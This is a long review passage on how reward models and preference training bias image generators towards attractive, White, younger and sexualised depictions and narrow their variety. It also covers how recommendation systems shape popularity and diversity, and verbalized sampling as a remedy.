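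A portrait can win a comparison because the picture is better or because the person is better looking. Mannering and colleagues tried to separate the two by using real photographs. They told 47 online participants that AI had made every picture, although half were real portraits from the CelebA-HQ collection. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces, some by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Everyone then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

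The main analysis compared the two real photographs in each set. Since no generator had made either one, neither should have looked better generated than the other. But participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher for both quality (p = 0.0018) and aesthetics (p = 0.0006).

The bias was stronger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028, one-sided test). A one-sided test looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value, to about 0.056, which is just above the usual 5% threshold.

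Mannering and colleagues simulated a leaderboard that gives some idea of the size of these effects. They matched the less attractive real photograph in each set against the more attractive AI face and calculated Elo ratings, which turn wins and losses into points, as in chess. The AI faces led by 117 points under the quality instruction and 131 under the aesthetic one, equivalent to winning about 66% and 68% of comparisons. The wording of the instruction therefore made little difference when one face was much more attractive.

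When the researchers matched the more attractive real photograph against the less attractive AI face, the real photographs led by only 12 points overall. But the real faces in this comparison were only 10 points more attractive than the AI faces, whereas the AI faces in the first comparison were 34 points more attractive than the real ones. The published averages imply that participants rated AI faces about 12 points more attractive than real ones overall.

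The study has some weaknesses. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so a high ranking may have raised the later rating. Attractive people may also appear in better-lit photographs, and better lighting would be a good reason to rank those pictures higher. Participants who took longer tended to show less bias, but the trend was not statistically reliable.

Familiarity did not reliably predict the rankings, though it probably should have if raters favoured attractive faces because those faces seemed familiar. With only 47 participants, the study could have missed a small effect.

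Most reward models show the same bias. Mannering and colleagues used software to edit 100 portraits, strengthening or weakening one of 40 features at a time, such as baldness, smiling or attractiveness. This produced 16,000 pictures. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the scores of four preference-trained models: HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). It was not among the five features most strongly correlated with the scores of CLIP or the LAION predictor. Since HPSv2.1 and PickScore are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, this is good evidence that they acquired the bias from preference data.

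ImageReward had a weaker correlation with attractiveness (0.30), and the correlation disappeared when the researchers supplied a detailed caption for each picture. Its raters were given the fewest instructions about personal taste, and they scored each picture on several qualities before ranking. Either could explain the smaller bias, as could differences in the pictures or the underlying model.

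Editing a face to look more attractive may also change other things, such as the quality of the picture. But on unedited photographs, HPSv3's scores still correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in each of two collections, which means attractiveness accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores.

Mannering and colleagues then used these scores to fine-tune two generators. They trained Stable Diffusion v1.5, a general image generator, to raise its HPSv2.1 score, and a face-only generator to raise its PickScore. After each of three rounds, each generator produced 5,000 images, and a separate model rated the faces for attractiveness from 0 to 1. The average rating rose for both generators.

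The ratings also became less spread out, partly because many faces were nearing the top of the scale. The changes in age, sex and race are clearer evidence of lost variety. The researchers generated 1,000 faces from the same noise before and after training. The faces tended to become younger and more feminine, and those that had looked non-White often came to look White.

Noise optimisation could override a direct request. When asked for "a photo of an unattractive face", PixArt-α, another generator, drew faces with an average attractiveness of 0.15. Optimising for HPSv2.1 for 20 steps raised that average to 0.87. The HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, even though the pictures now contradicted the request. In a smaller test with 300 pictures, 61 faces changed from male to female and three from female to male.

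Most of these changes point towards an ideal. HPSv2.1's scores rose as edits made a face more oval and fell as they made it chubbier, and PickScore's were higher for younger faces. Averageness may contribute, but the most attractive faces seem to lie slightly to one side of the average. Researchers could test for averaging by measuring how far generated faces lie from an average face, as Kleisner and colleagues did with photographs, and comparing the distances before and after tuning.

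Mannering and colleagues also tried to remove the bias from the scores by estimating how much attractiveness contributed to each one and subtracting most of that amount. For pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this cut the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's score from 0.33 to 0.09. A generator trained on the corrected scores might still learn to get high scores in other ways, such as by making people look younger or adding make-up.

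### Race, sex and occupation

Abdel Magid and colleagues tested reward models on sets of pictures that differed mainly in the race or sex of the person. When a request named an occupation, the models tended to give higher scores to pictures of whichever sex mostly does that job, such as women for nursing. The gap between women's and men's scores tracked women's share of each job in official American employment statistics.

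This could reflect frequency or stereotype, but frequency cannot explain all of it. The reward models scored men higher in many mostly female jobs, yet did not score women higher in mostly male ones. The difference in scores between the sexes was smaller when pictures showed a uniform or a workplace. A reward model may therefore use a person's sex as a clue to whether the picture shows the right job, and rely on it less when there are better clues.

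Even when a reward model's scores follow job statistics, the pictures chosen by score do not match them. Suppose 60% of the people in a job are women, and a generator draws women 60% of the time. If the reward model always scores pictures of women slightly higher, keeping the best of four selects a woman's picture 97% of the time, because a man's is kept only when all four show men (0.4⁴, or 2.6%).

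Race followed a different pattern. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest for both flattering requests and unflattering ones, such as "a photo of a dishonest person". This consistency suggests a general preference for White faces rather than a stereotype about who is dishonest. The preference could have come from raters' taste or from the number of White people in the training pictures.

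Abdel Magid and colleagues then used noise optimisation to see how optimising for these scores changes pictures. They needed to start with pictures of people of different races, but their requests, such as "a photo of a doctor working in a hospital", did not mention race, and the generators rarely drew a varied set of people. The researchers therefore searched for noise that produced, for example, a Black woman, and optimised that noise for each reward model.

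| Optimised for | Pictures of non-White people classified as White afterwards |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

For Black people alone, the figure was above 80% with both HPS and ImageReward. White people almost always stayed White. Optimising for ImageReward also changed women into men more than 39% of the time, whereas HPSv2.1 shifted faces the opposite way in Mannering and colleagues' test. The direction of the change therefore depends on the reward model, the request or both.

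The CLIP result shows that this effect can occur without preference pairs. HPS started as CLIP and was then trained on human choices, which might explain its much higher figure. Some of the gap could also come from optimising harder for HPS, because the scores have different scales and the researchers gave each a different weight, from 0.01 for CLIP to 5 for HPS.

Another doubt is that the generators seldom drew the people in the starting pictures without a special search, so almost any disturbance of the noise might have returned the pictures to the usual White person. The researchers partly answered this by running the optimisation in reverse, to lower the score. Non-White people then mostly stayed non-White, so the direction of the change mattered, not just the disturbance.

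Noise optimisation pushes one picture at a time towards a higher score and leaves the generator unchanged, so it is not training either. It can show what a reward model scores highly, but a trained generator may raise its score in another way, such as by sharpening the background. The classifier that judged race was also based on CLIP, and may share some of the reward models' errors.

PickScore's clearest effect was on sexualised content. Abdel Magid and colleagues asked three generators for full-body pictures of men and women doing everyday things, such as eating a pizza or holding a book. After optimisation for PickScore, the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as unsuitable for work rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Bare skin also increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

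The bare skin more likely comes from the tastes of the anonymous web users who made the choices in Pick-a-Pic, though the dataset's images and requests could also have contributed. Typicality is a poor explanation, because bare skin is not typical of pictures of people eating pizza.

### Reversing the preference labels

Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, tested whether preference labels change a video generator by reversing the labels and keeping everything else the same. They made 2.94 million pairs of pictures, with a man in one picture and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing in the other. They labelled the man as preferred in one copy of the data and the woman in the other, trained a reward model on each copy, and used each reward model to tune the same generator. They also tuned the generator with three existing reward models.

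The table shows their index converted to the share of videos that showed men when the request specified only "person" and an ethnicity. The middle column gives men's average score minus women's, in standard deviations.

| Reward model used for tuning | Its preference for men | Videos showing men |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | 0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
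| Trained to prefer men | 1.53 | 98% |
| Trained to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% |

Reversing the labels reduced the share of men from 98% to 65%, so labels can cause a demographic shift. But a computer assigned these labels with perfect consistency, and human raters are much less consistent. The strength of a reward model's preference did not determine the size of the change. HPSv2.1 favoured women only slightly, yet it reduced the share of men more than the reward model trained to prefer women did.

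The evidence about real raters is weaker. Cai and colleagues examined pairs of images in which raters had chosen between a man and a woman doing the same activity. Raters favoured men for 18 of 26 activities in HPDv2 and women for 11 of 18 in Pick-a-Pic, though the second split would often arise by chance. HPSv2.0 and PickScore lean the same way as their training data, which is consistent with their having learned the preference from raters.

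Two of the three existing reward models, HPSv2.1 and PickScore, made the videos less like the generator's usual output. Zhang and colleagues' account of typicality bias implies that training should have strengthened the generator's tendency to show men. Any such effect with these two models was too small to outweigh a slight preference for women.

When the request said only "person", most of the videos showed White people before preference training, and training hardly changed this. The share was about 89% before training, and afterwards it was 87% with HPSv2.0, 93% with HPSv2.1 and 88% with PickScore. Cai and colleagues report larger changes, but their index compares each group's share with an equal split among the groups that appear, and the number of groups varied from two to five.

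Cai and colleagues' results also conflict with the finding that HPS ranks White people highest. In their tests on pictures of everyday activities, HPSv2.0 and HPSv2.1 scored the seven ethnic groups almost equally, with White people slightly below an equal share. Abdel Magid and colleagues used different pictures and requests, including personality traits and jobs, so a reward model's racial preferences may vary with the task.

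A finished product can have other sources of bias. *Aligned but Stereotypical* (2025) reports that system prompts, the standing instructions that some image generators receive with each request, also affect the people shown. Rewriting these instructions changes the pictures without new training.

### Requests for unconventional pictures

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* that preference training makes image generators override requests for qualities such as blur, clashing colours or a frightened face. A polished, cheerful picture is usually a sensible response to a request for a dog in a park, but it is less faithful when the user has asked for qualities like these.

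One study used a language model to rewrite 300 ordinary captions so that each asked for two to four qualities that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting or missing detail. Several image generators then made pictures from both versions of each caption. A language model judged which picture better matched the rewritten caption, and its judgements agreed well with people's.

The reward models often gave the higher score to the picture that matched the request less well. The table shows how often each one scored the better match higher. BLIP, like CLIP, learned from captioned pictures rather than preference pairs.

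| Scoring model | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

Most of these reward models are built on CLIP or BLIP, which could recognise what the user had asked for. The preference-trained models did worse, and HPSv3 did worse than guessing. Their errors are therefore unlikely to be due to the requests being too hard to understand.

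How HPSv3's developers chose their data may explain part of this. Raters had to agree with professional artists at least 80% of the time, and the developers kept only pairs on which agreement among raters was very high. This removes careless answers, but also pairs on which tastes differ. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs has little chance to learn that some people want a grainy photograph.

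Real art also scored poorly. Guo and colleagues paired 2,928 deliberately unconventional photographs with clean AI versions of the same subjects. Even when the request described the unconventional style, HPSv3 scored the clean version 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale from roughly 0 to 15. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, and about 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86, which would have placed human art tenth of twelve on HPSv3's leaderboard of image generators.

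Generators tuned on such scores sometimes inherited the problem. DanceFlux is a version of the generator Flux Dev tuned further with HPSv2.1 and CLIP. On about 64% of the unconventional requests, its picture was no closer to the request than the picture it drew for the ordinary caption. It failed in this way significantly more often than Flux Dev.

There is a similar contrast with emotions. Guo and colleagues wrote 30 neutral scenes and asked for images of each one with a happy, sad, angry or fearful person in it. They used BLIP to score how well the face showed the requested emotion.

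| Requested emotion | Flux Dev | DanceFlux |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Sad | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Angry | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Fearful | 0.50 | 0.33 |

DanceFlux, a further-tuned version of Flux Dev, is better than Flux Dev at generating happy faces but worse at faces showing other emotions. The further tuning is the likely cause. When a user asks for an angry face, a smiling one is more conventional and less faithful to the request.

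Other tuned generators did not have this problem to the same degree. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 tuned on PickScore drew more polished pictures than its starting model but did not fail detectably more often on the unconventional requests. The choice of reward model may matter, since PickScore had also been much better than HPSv2.1 at recognising which picture matched the request. Flux Krea, which a company tuned to its own team's taste, followed unconventional requests better than the other Flux models, but it started from a less processed version of Flux, so its success may have little to do with whose taste it learned.

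### Preference mode collapse

In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied whether tuning also narrows the range of pictures a generator can draw. They call it "preference mode collapse" when a generator settles on a few high-scoring kinds of picture. Their test, DivGenBench, has 3,200 requests, split equally among faces, art styles, layouts and tones. One asks for an elderly South Asian woman with arched eyebrows and a necklace, and another for a fire hydrant in the Rococo style.

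The four measures work as follows:

- Face similarity is the average resemblance between all pairs of generated faces, so a lower figure means more variety.
- Style coverage estimates how much of the range of real paintings the generated pictures cover.
- Layout variety measures how differently objects are placed when the generator repeats the same request.
- Tonal variety measures how much brightness, contrast and colour saturation vary between pictures.

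In most requests, users name the features they want. If different requests produce the same face, the generator has lost variety and also failed to do what the users asked. A chatbot that tells the same joke each time also lacks variety, but every answer may still be acceptable.

Chen and colleagues tuned the generator FLUX.1 Dev with HPSv2.1, using three existing methods and one of their own, D²-Align. The table also gives each tuned model's HPSv2.1 score and its result on GenEval, which checks whether the requested objects appear correctly.

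| Generator | HPSv2.1 score | GenEval | Face similarity | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Dev | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.623 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

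The two methods that raised the HPSv2.1 score most also reduced variety the most. Flow-GRPO cut style coverage by three-quarters. Both methods also made the images less faithful to requests, lowering the GenEval score from 0.663 to about 0.52.

SRPO used the same reward model, but its images became more varied on three of the four measures. This may not contradict the pattern, because SRPO's HPSv2.1 score fell slightly, so it had hardly optimised for the reward. It also trained for only 20 steps, compared with 300 for DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO. FLUX.1 Dev may already have had some preference training, in which case the table understates the total loss of variety.

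When Chen and colleagues added CLIP's score, which rewards images that match the request, to HPSv2.1's, Flow-GRPO's style coverage rose from 0.044 to 0.133 and its GenEval result from 0.517 to 0.636. The method and number of steps were the same, so the narrow range came at least partly from the reward and was not simply a side effect of reinforcement learning. Adding CLIP's score recovered much of what had been lost, although styles and tones remained less varied than before tuning.

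D²-Align tries to correct the reward model's taste. HPSv2.1 turns a picture and a request into two lists of numbers and scores how closely they point in the same direction. Chen and colleagues noticed that it gave high scores to glossy pictures even when the request called for a plain style. Adding the word "realistic" to the request lowered those scores. Instead of choosing such words by hand, they had a computer learn the adjustment:

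1. Leave the generator unchanged and let it draw pictures for many requests.
2. Learn one list of numbers, b, that adjusts every request so that these pictures score as highly as possible. The adjusted request is e₋ + 1.5 × (e₊ − e₋), where e₊ and e₋ are the original request's numbers with b added and subtracted, each rescaled to a standard length.
3. Fix b, and train the generator for 20 steps on the adjusted score.

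This probably works because the generator's original pictures already score well after the adjustment, so adding gloss raises the score less. The short training may also help, but it doesn't fully explain the result. Chen and colleagues found that the adjustment improved every measure compared with training on the uncorrected score.

For each of 100 requests, they also asked 20 people to choose the best of five pictures, one from each generator in the table. People chose D²-Align's picture 48.2% of the time, although its HPSv2.1 score was the third highest. At least part of the collapse seems to come from training that exploits the reward model's errors, such as scoring glossy pictures too highly, rather than from a taste that raters share. If the collapse had given people more of what they like, they should have preferred pictures from the generators with the highest scores.

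## Recommendation systems

Recommendation systems choose which existing songs, products or posts to show each person. Like models in preference training, they learn from approval, so they should drift towards typical items if approval generally favours the typical. The evidence mostly points to other tendencies. Recommenders often favour popular items, which can be quite unusual, and social media feeds favour provocative posts. Systems that adapt to each user come closest to the predicted pattern, but they move towards the centre of that user's taste rather than the centre of a category.

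### Learning from clicks

Most recommenders learn mainly from what people do. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes how Twitter (now X) ranked tweets in April 2023. Its algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would repost a tweet, reply to it, watch its video or spend at least two minutes on it. TikTok reportedly predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

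Some services also ask for ratings. Netflix used to ask for one to five stars and now asks for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. But *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) points out that a system can predict ratings well and still be bad at ranking what someone should watch next.

A common method, collaborative filtering, recommends what similar people chose, as in "customers who bought this also bought". One version gives every user and every item a short list of numbers, then scores an item for a user by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If a user has 0.9 for comedy and 0.1 for horror, and a film has 0.8 and 0.3, the film scores 0.75 for that user. In practice the system learns the numbers from past choices, and the numbers seldom have labels as clear as "comedy" or "horror".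 The method needs no description of the film, so it has no direct information about how typical the film is.

A rater has instructions and deliberately compares two answers, while a recommender user's click may express curiosity, boredom or anger. The rater also sees both answers, but the user sees only what the system has selected, which is a tiny part of what exists. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, people write roughly 400 million posts a day on X, and each user reads only a few hundred.

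People also click more on items near the top of a list. To imitate this, Chaney and colleagues' simulation multiplied an item's appeal by its rank to the power of −0.8. An item in tenth place keeps 16% of its appeal, so it must be more than six times as appealing as the top item to be clicked instead.

A recommender can only pick from what people have already made, unlike a tuned image generator, which can draw an averaged face that nobody has. A music service, for example, cannot play an average of existing songs unless someone has recorded it.

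### Popular but not typical

Queen's "Bohemian Rhapsody" is one of the best-known rock songs. It lasts almost six minutes, has no chorus and includes a mock opera, so it is far from the average rock song. A competent three-minute love song may be close to that average even if nobody has streamed it.

Popularity is how frequently people choose an item. Popularity bias means recommending popular items more often than people's tastes justify, which need not make recommendations more typical. On the American singles chart, the biggest hits were slightly less typical than their competitors, so a system that favoured hits might lead listeners slightly away from the average song.

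A recommender built on a language model could acquire popularity bias without any click data. If its training text mentions some films far more often than others, it may favour those films, just as a chatbot favoured California and Texas when researchers asked it for a US state. This is an inference from how such models answer other questions.

### How an early lead grows

Suppose listeners like two songs equally, and song A has 51 plays and song B has 49. An app lists the song with more plays first, and 64 of every 100 listeners play the top song.

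| New plays | Song A | Song B | A's share of all plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 49 | 51% |
| 100 | 115 | 85 | 57.5% |
| 1,000 | 691 | 409 | 62.8% |
| 10,000 | 6,451 | 3,649 | 63.9% |

One song's lead has grown from two plays to thousands. Someone who treated the new plays as preferences and applied the Bradley–Terry formula would calculate a gap of 0.58 between the songs' scores, although the true gap is zero.

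The loop can also keep a worse song in first place. Suppose that 60% of listeners would choose song B over song A if the order made no difference. The top position multiplies a song's odds by 64/36, or about 1.8, so if A is listed first, it still gets 54% of the new plays. If B had been listed first, it would have got 73%.

The lead grows because the app always puts the song with more plays first. If the app instead put each song first in proportion to its share of past plays, and listeners liked both equally, the lead would shrink. A song with 60% of past plays, for example, would get about 53% of the next ones. A language model can likewise copy its raters' preferences without exaggerating them.

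Preference pairs avoid this particular loop, because the rater sees both outputs and developers can vary their order.

### Variety for each person and across everyone

A recommender can make each person's choices more varied while making different people's choices more alike. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with four people who each consume a different item (A, B, C or D). If a recommender leads them all to consume A and B, each person consumes two items instead of one, but the group as a whole consumes two instead of four.

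Conversely, each person's variety can fall while the differences between people increase. This happens if four people who each listened to the same four items now listen to only one, with each person choosing a different item. Each item's share of the total stays the same.

In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009), Fleder and Hosanagar used mathematical models and simulations to show that collaborative filtering can lead each person to buy a wider variety of products while reducing the variety bought overall. The method depends on past purchases or views, so it cannot recommend an item that hardly anyone has bought or viewed. It may introduce shoppers to products they had never heard of, but usually ones that many others have already bought.

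Chaney and colleagues simulated recommendation systems that learn from choices they have influenced. They created communities of 100 users with fixed tastes and added ten new items at each step. Every user chose one item per step, based on its appeal and its place in the list. They compared four common kinds of recommender with random recommendations and with ideal ones, which ranked items by their true value to the user.

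In a simulated recommendation service, the similarity of two users was the number of items both had chosen divided by the number that at least one had chosen. Two users who each chose ten items, with five in common, would score 5/15, or 33%. When the recommender was trained only once, similar users briefly became more alike than under ideal recommendations, and then the excess disappeared. When it was retrained at every step, the excess kept growing, without a matching gain in how much users enjoyed their choices. Recommending by popularity made randomly paired users most alike.

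The simulation may understate how much recommenders can help users. Its users already knew about 98% of an item's value to them before choosing it, so a system could help by moving good items up the list but could rarely show them something they didn't expect to like. But the simulation also ignored boredom, and Chaney and colleagues expect the harm would be greater if users valued a set of similar items less than a varied one.

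They also warn that the loop can distort tests of accuracy. Developers often test a new recommender by checking whether it predicts past choices. If an older system influenced those choices, the test favours recommenders that resemble the older one.

### Field experiments on shoppers and listeners

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) analyses an experiment on the Canadian website of a large retailer. The site had about 1.1 million visitors over two weeks in August 2013. Most saw no recommendations. About a tenth saw products that buyers of the same item had also bought, and another tenth saw products that viewers of the same item had also viewed.

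Holtz and colleagues ran their experiment on 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast there. For two weeks in 2019, the app's home page offered everyone ten podcasts to try. One group saw the podcasts that were most popular among people of the same age group, sex and country. The other group saw the podcasts that a neural network predicted each person would follow, based on their music history.

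| | Shop: "also bought" recommendations compared with none | Spotify: personal picks compared with popular ones |
|---|---|---|
| Variety per person | No clear change | 11.5% lower |
| Differences between people | Not reported | 6.0% higher |
| Concentration across everyone | Higher: the top product type's share of sales rose from 2.2% to 5.6% | Lower: the Gini coefficient fell from 0.69 to 0.64 |

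The Gini coefficient is 0 if every item is equally popular and close to 1 if a few items account for almost everything. Holtz and colleagues attribute the contrast between the experiments partly to different measures of variety. That cannot be the whole explanation, because even on the same measure, the Gini coefficient, the shop's figure rose while the podcasts' fell. A more likely reason is that the shop's recommendations replaced an empty space, whereas Spotify's personal picks replaced a list of popular podcasts, which concentrates listening by design.

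Neither figure for individual variety is very reliable. Most buyers in the shop bought only one item, so the experiment could hardly detect a change in variety. On Spotify, the 11.5% compares only people who played a podcast, and personal picks led 36% more people to play one. These extra listeners may have had narrower interests than those who would have listened anyway. Holtz and colleagues estimated the effect on people who would have listened under either system, and the variety of what they played also fell. The effects faded quickly after the experiment ended.

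Despite the popularity bias in the shop, "also bought" recommendations increased sales of products at every level of popularity. Buyers who saw them purchased an average of 2.56 items, compared with 2.44 for those who saw none. Popular products gained more, so obscure ones lost market share. Shoppers also bought a wider mix of product types, but similar shoppers explored the same ones. Among films, the most popular genre's share of sales was 11 points higher with the recommendations than without.

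Music streaming as a whole seems to make people's listening less alike. *The Impact of Music Streaming on the Similarity of Listening Behavior* (2017) compared pairs of listeners before and after they adopted Spotify. Their listening histories became less similar, and the change lasted at least five months. Access to a huge catalogue could have caused this even without recommendations.

### The centre of one person's taste

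A recommendation system that serves everyone the same hits ignores individual taste. Personalisation shifts recommendations towards what is typical of each user's taste, but a jazz fan who is served the most typical jazz may still get very little variety.

In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) directly measured how close the songs a person plays are to the centre of that person's taste, using a month of listening by more than 100 million people. Spotify represents each song by 40 numbers, so that songs which often appear near each other in playlists get similar numbers. The centre is the average of these numbers across the songs the person plays. This measure comes close to the strict definition of typicality, with one person's listening as the category.

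Songs selected by an algorithm or editor were almost always more similar to one another than those people chose themselves. People whose listening became more varied over a year relied less on such selections. The algorithm may have narrowed people's listening, or people may have used it when they wanted more of the same and searched for themselves when they wanted a change.

A one-week experiment with 540,000 users of Spotify's free service gives stronger evidence that a song gets played because it is close to the listener's centre. To fill playlists for particular decades, the app ranked songs either by popularity or by closeness to the listener's centre. The table shows how the results changed when the app used closeness instead of popularity.

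| | Listeners with broad tastes | Listeners with narrow tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Songs played | +10.0% | +25.7% |
| Songs skipped | +4.7% | +2.9% |

A system that learned from these plays would move away from general hits and towards each listener's own typical song. The gain was smaller for people with broad tastes, perhaps because the centre of their taste describes them badly. Someone who loves both funk and Gregorian chant may have no interest in a song that falls between the two. The centre of a person's taste can therefore resemble a prototype that no real member of the category matches.

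Getting people to play more music this week may not keep them satisfied. Among equally active Spotify subscribers, those who listened to more varied music were up to 25 percentage points less likely to have left the service a year later. Anderson and colleagues caution that varied listening may simply be a sign that someone loves music.

### Matching the spread of a person's interests

A recommendation is seldom true or false, so an accurate list can mean one that reflects the real spread of a person's interests, or one that fits what the person would want on reflection.

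*Calibrated Recommendations* (2018), by Harald Steck of Netflix, developed the idea of matching recommendations to the spread of a user's interests. If someone has watched 70 romances and 30 action films, a calibrated list would contain about 70% romances and 30% action films. A system that picks the film most likely to succeed each time may recommend only romances, just as "woman" is the best guess for every worker in an occupation that is 85% female.

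Steck's method scores whole lists, maximising (1 − λ) times the list's total predicted score, minus λ times the KL divergence between the genre proportions in the person's history and those in the list. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much calibration matters. Suppose a list has ten films, and the system gives each romance a score of 0.7 and each action film 0.3. The KL figures below are calculated after mixing the history's proportions into the list's with a weight of 1%, because a genre missing from the list would otherwise make the penalty infinite.

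| Romances and action films | Total score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 7.0 | 1.13 |
| 9 and 1 | 6.6 | 0.15 |
| 8 and 2 | 6.2 | 0.03 |
| 7 and 3 | 5.8 | 0 |

Adding the first action film removes most of the penalty. With λ at 0.5, the best list has nine romances and one action film, and the list matches the person's history exactly only when λ exceeds about 0.94. A moderate weight on calibration therefore keeps a minor interest in the list but gives it less than its full share.

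A recommender's data record how each person divides their time, which a set of preference pairs does not. But this record also reflects what the service recommended earlier. If action films make up 30% of someone's viewing time but the service rarely offered them, that figure may understate how much the person likes them, and a list calibrated to it would preserve the error.

### What people click on and what they want

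Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking matched what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm selected for each of 806 American users, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about every tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Tweets that the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the latest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. Overall, users wanted the algorithm's tweets very slightly more than the latest ones (by 0.06), but they wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18). Yet in Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with this ranking.

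These results are evidence against a general tendency to favour whatever is pleasant and easy to process. They are weaker evidence about typicality, which Milli and colleagues did not measure. An angry attack on the other party may be unusual among all tweets but typical of political ones. Engagement is also a poor measure of liking, since people reply to posts they hate. A rater's choice between two chatbot answers resembles the survey more than the clicks, so preference training may not reward provocation in the same way.

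Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by what the user wanted to see. The ten most wanted tweets were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's ten, mainly because they included fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side remained about as common. Asking people what they want can therefore reward agreement, much as ratings can make a chatbot sycophantic. But the pool was small and half of it came from the engagement algorithm, so it may have contained few civil tweets from the other side.

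Platforms do use some stated preferences. In the 2025 version of their paper, Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed that using surveys about individual posts in ranking can improve user retention. Survey answers are harder to predict than clicks because they are far scarcer.

A later audit, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), found a similar conflict on X. It covered 715 American users recruited in autumn 2024, and a language model labelled which of 19 basic values, such as caring or tradition, each post expressed. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to express the values those users said they held (an average correlation of 0.30), but the values that the algorithm promoted tended to correlate negatively with the users' own (−0.15). The mismatch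 was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

Replies may explain part of this. People generally liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Replies made up only 6.8% of the likes, reposts and replies that Epstein and colleagues recorded, but X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If reposts counted the same as likes, replies could carry about two-thirds of the total weight. A user who argues with a post would then see more posts like it. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation experimentally, and their records of personal engagement come from only 149 people.

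## What happens when the suspected causes are changed

Researchers can test the rival explanations by trying different remedies for repetitive output. If raters' bias towards typical text narrows a model's answers, changing only the raters, their instructions or the reward model should make the answers more varied. If narrow demonstrations are responsible, more varied ones should help without any change to the preference data. If the training objective is responsible, a new objective should help with the same data and reward model.

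A remedy can work without removing the cause of the problem. For example, rewarding a model extra for rare answers would offset a loss of variety from any source. Changing one suspected cause while holding the rest fixed is more informative, but few published remedies do that.

### Asking for several answers at once

The simplest remedy, which Zhang and colleagues call verbalized sampling, involves no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of just one joke. The user can also ask only for unlikely answers, such as those with a probability below 10%, and lowering this limit makes the answers more varied.

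The idea is that a collapsed model gives the most likely reply to any request, but that reply depends on the request. If a user asks for one joke, the most likely reply is the model's stock joke, but if the user asks for five, it is a list, which normally contains five different jokes. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a completely collapsed model, a plain list can at best give each item equal weight, while a list that states each item's probability can approximate the base model's proportions.

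Zhang and colleagues tested this by collecting 30 responses to each of 100 prompts for poems, for stories and for jokes. A computer scored the variety of meaning from 0 to 100, and people rated the difference between pairs of outputs from 1 to 4. The last column of the table, calculated from the study's averages, shows how much of the gain a plain list achieves without probabilities.

| | One at a time | Plain list | Verbalized sampling | Share of gain from the list |
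|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, computer | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 66% |
| Stories, computer | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 59% |
| Jokes, computer | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 89% |
| Poems, people | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 | 35% |
| Stories, people | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 | 6% |
| Jokes, people | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 | 93% |

Verbalized sampling multiplied the computer's variety scores by 1.6 to 2.1, and most of that gain came from asking for a list. When people rated the variety of poems and stories, asking for probabilities accounted for a larger share of the gain than it did in the computer's scores. These shares are rough because each set of human ratings covers only 90 pairs of outputs on ten topics.

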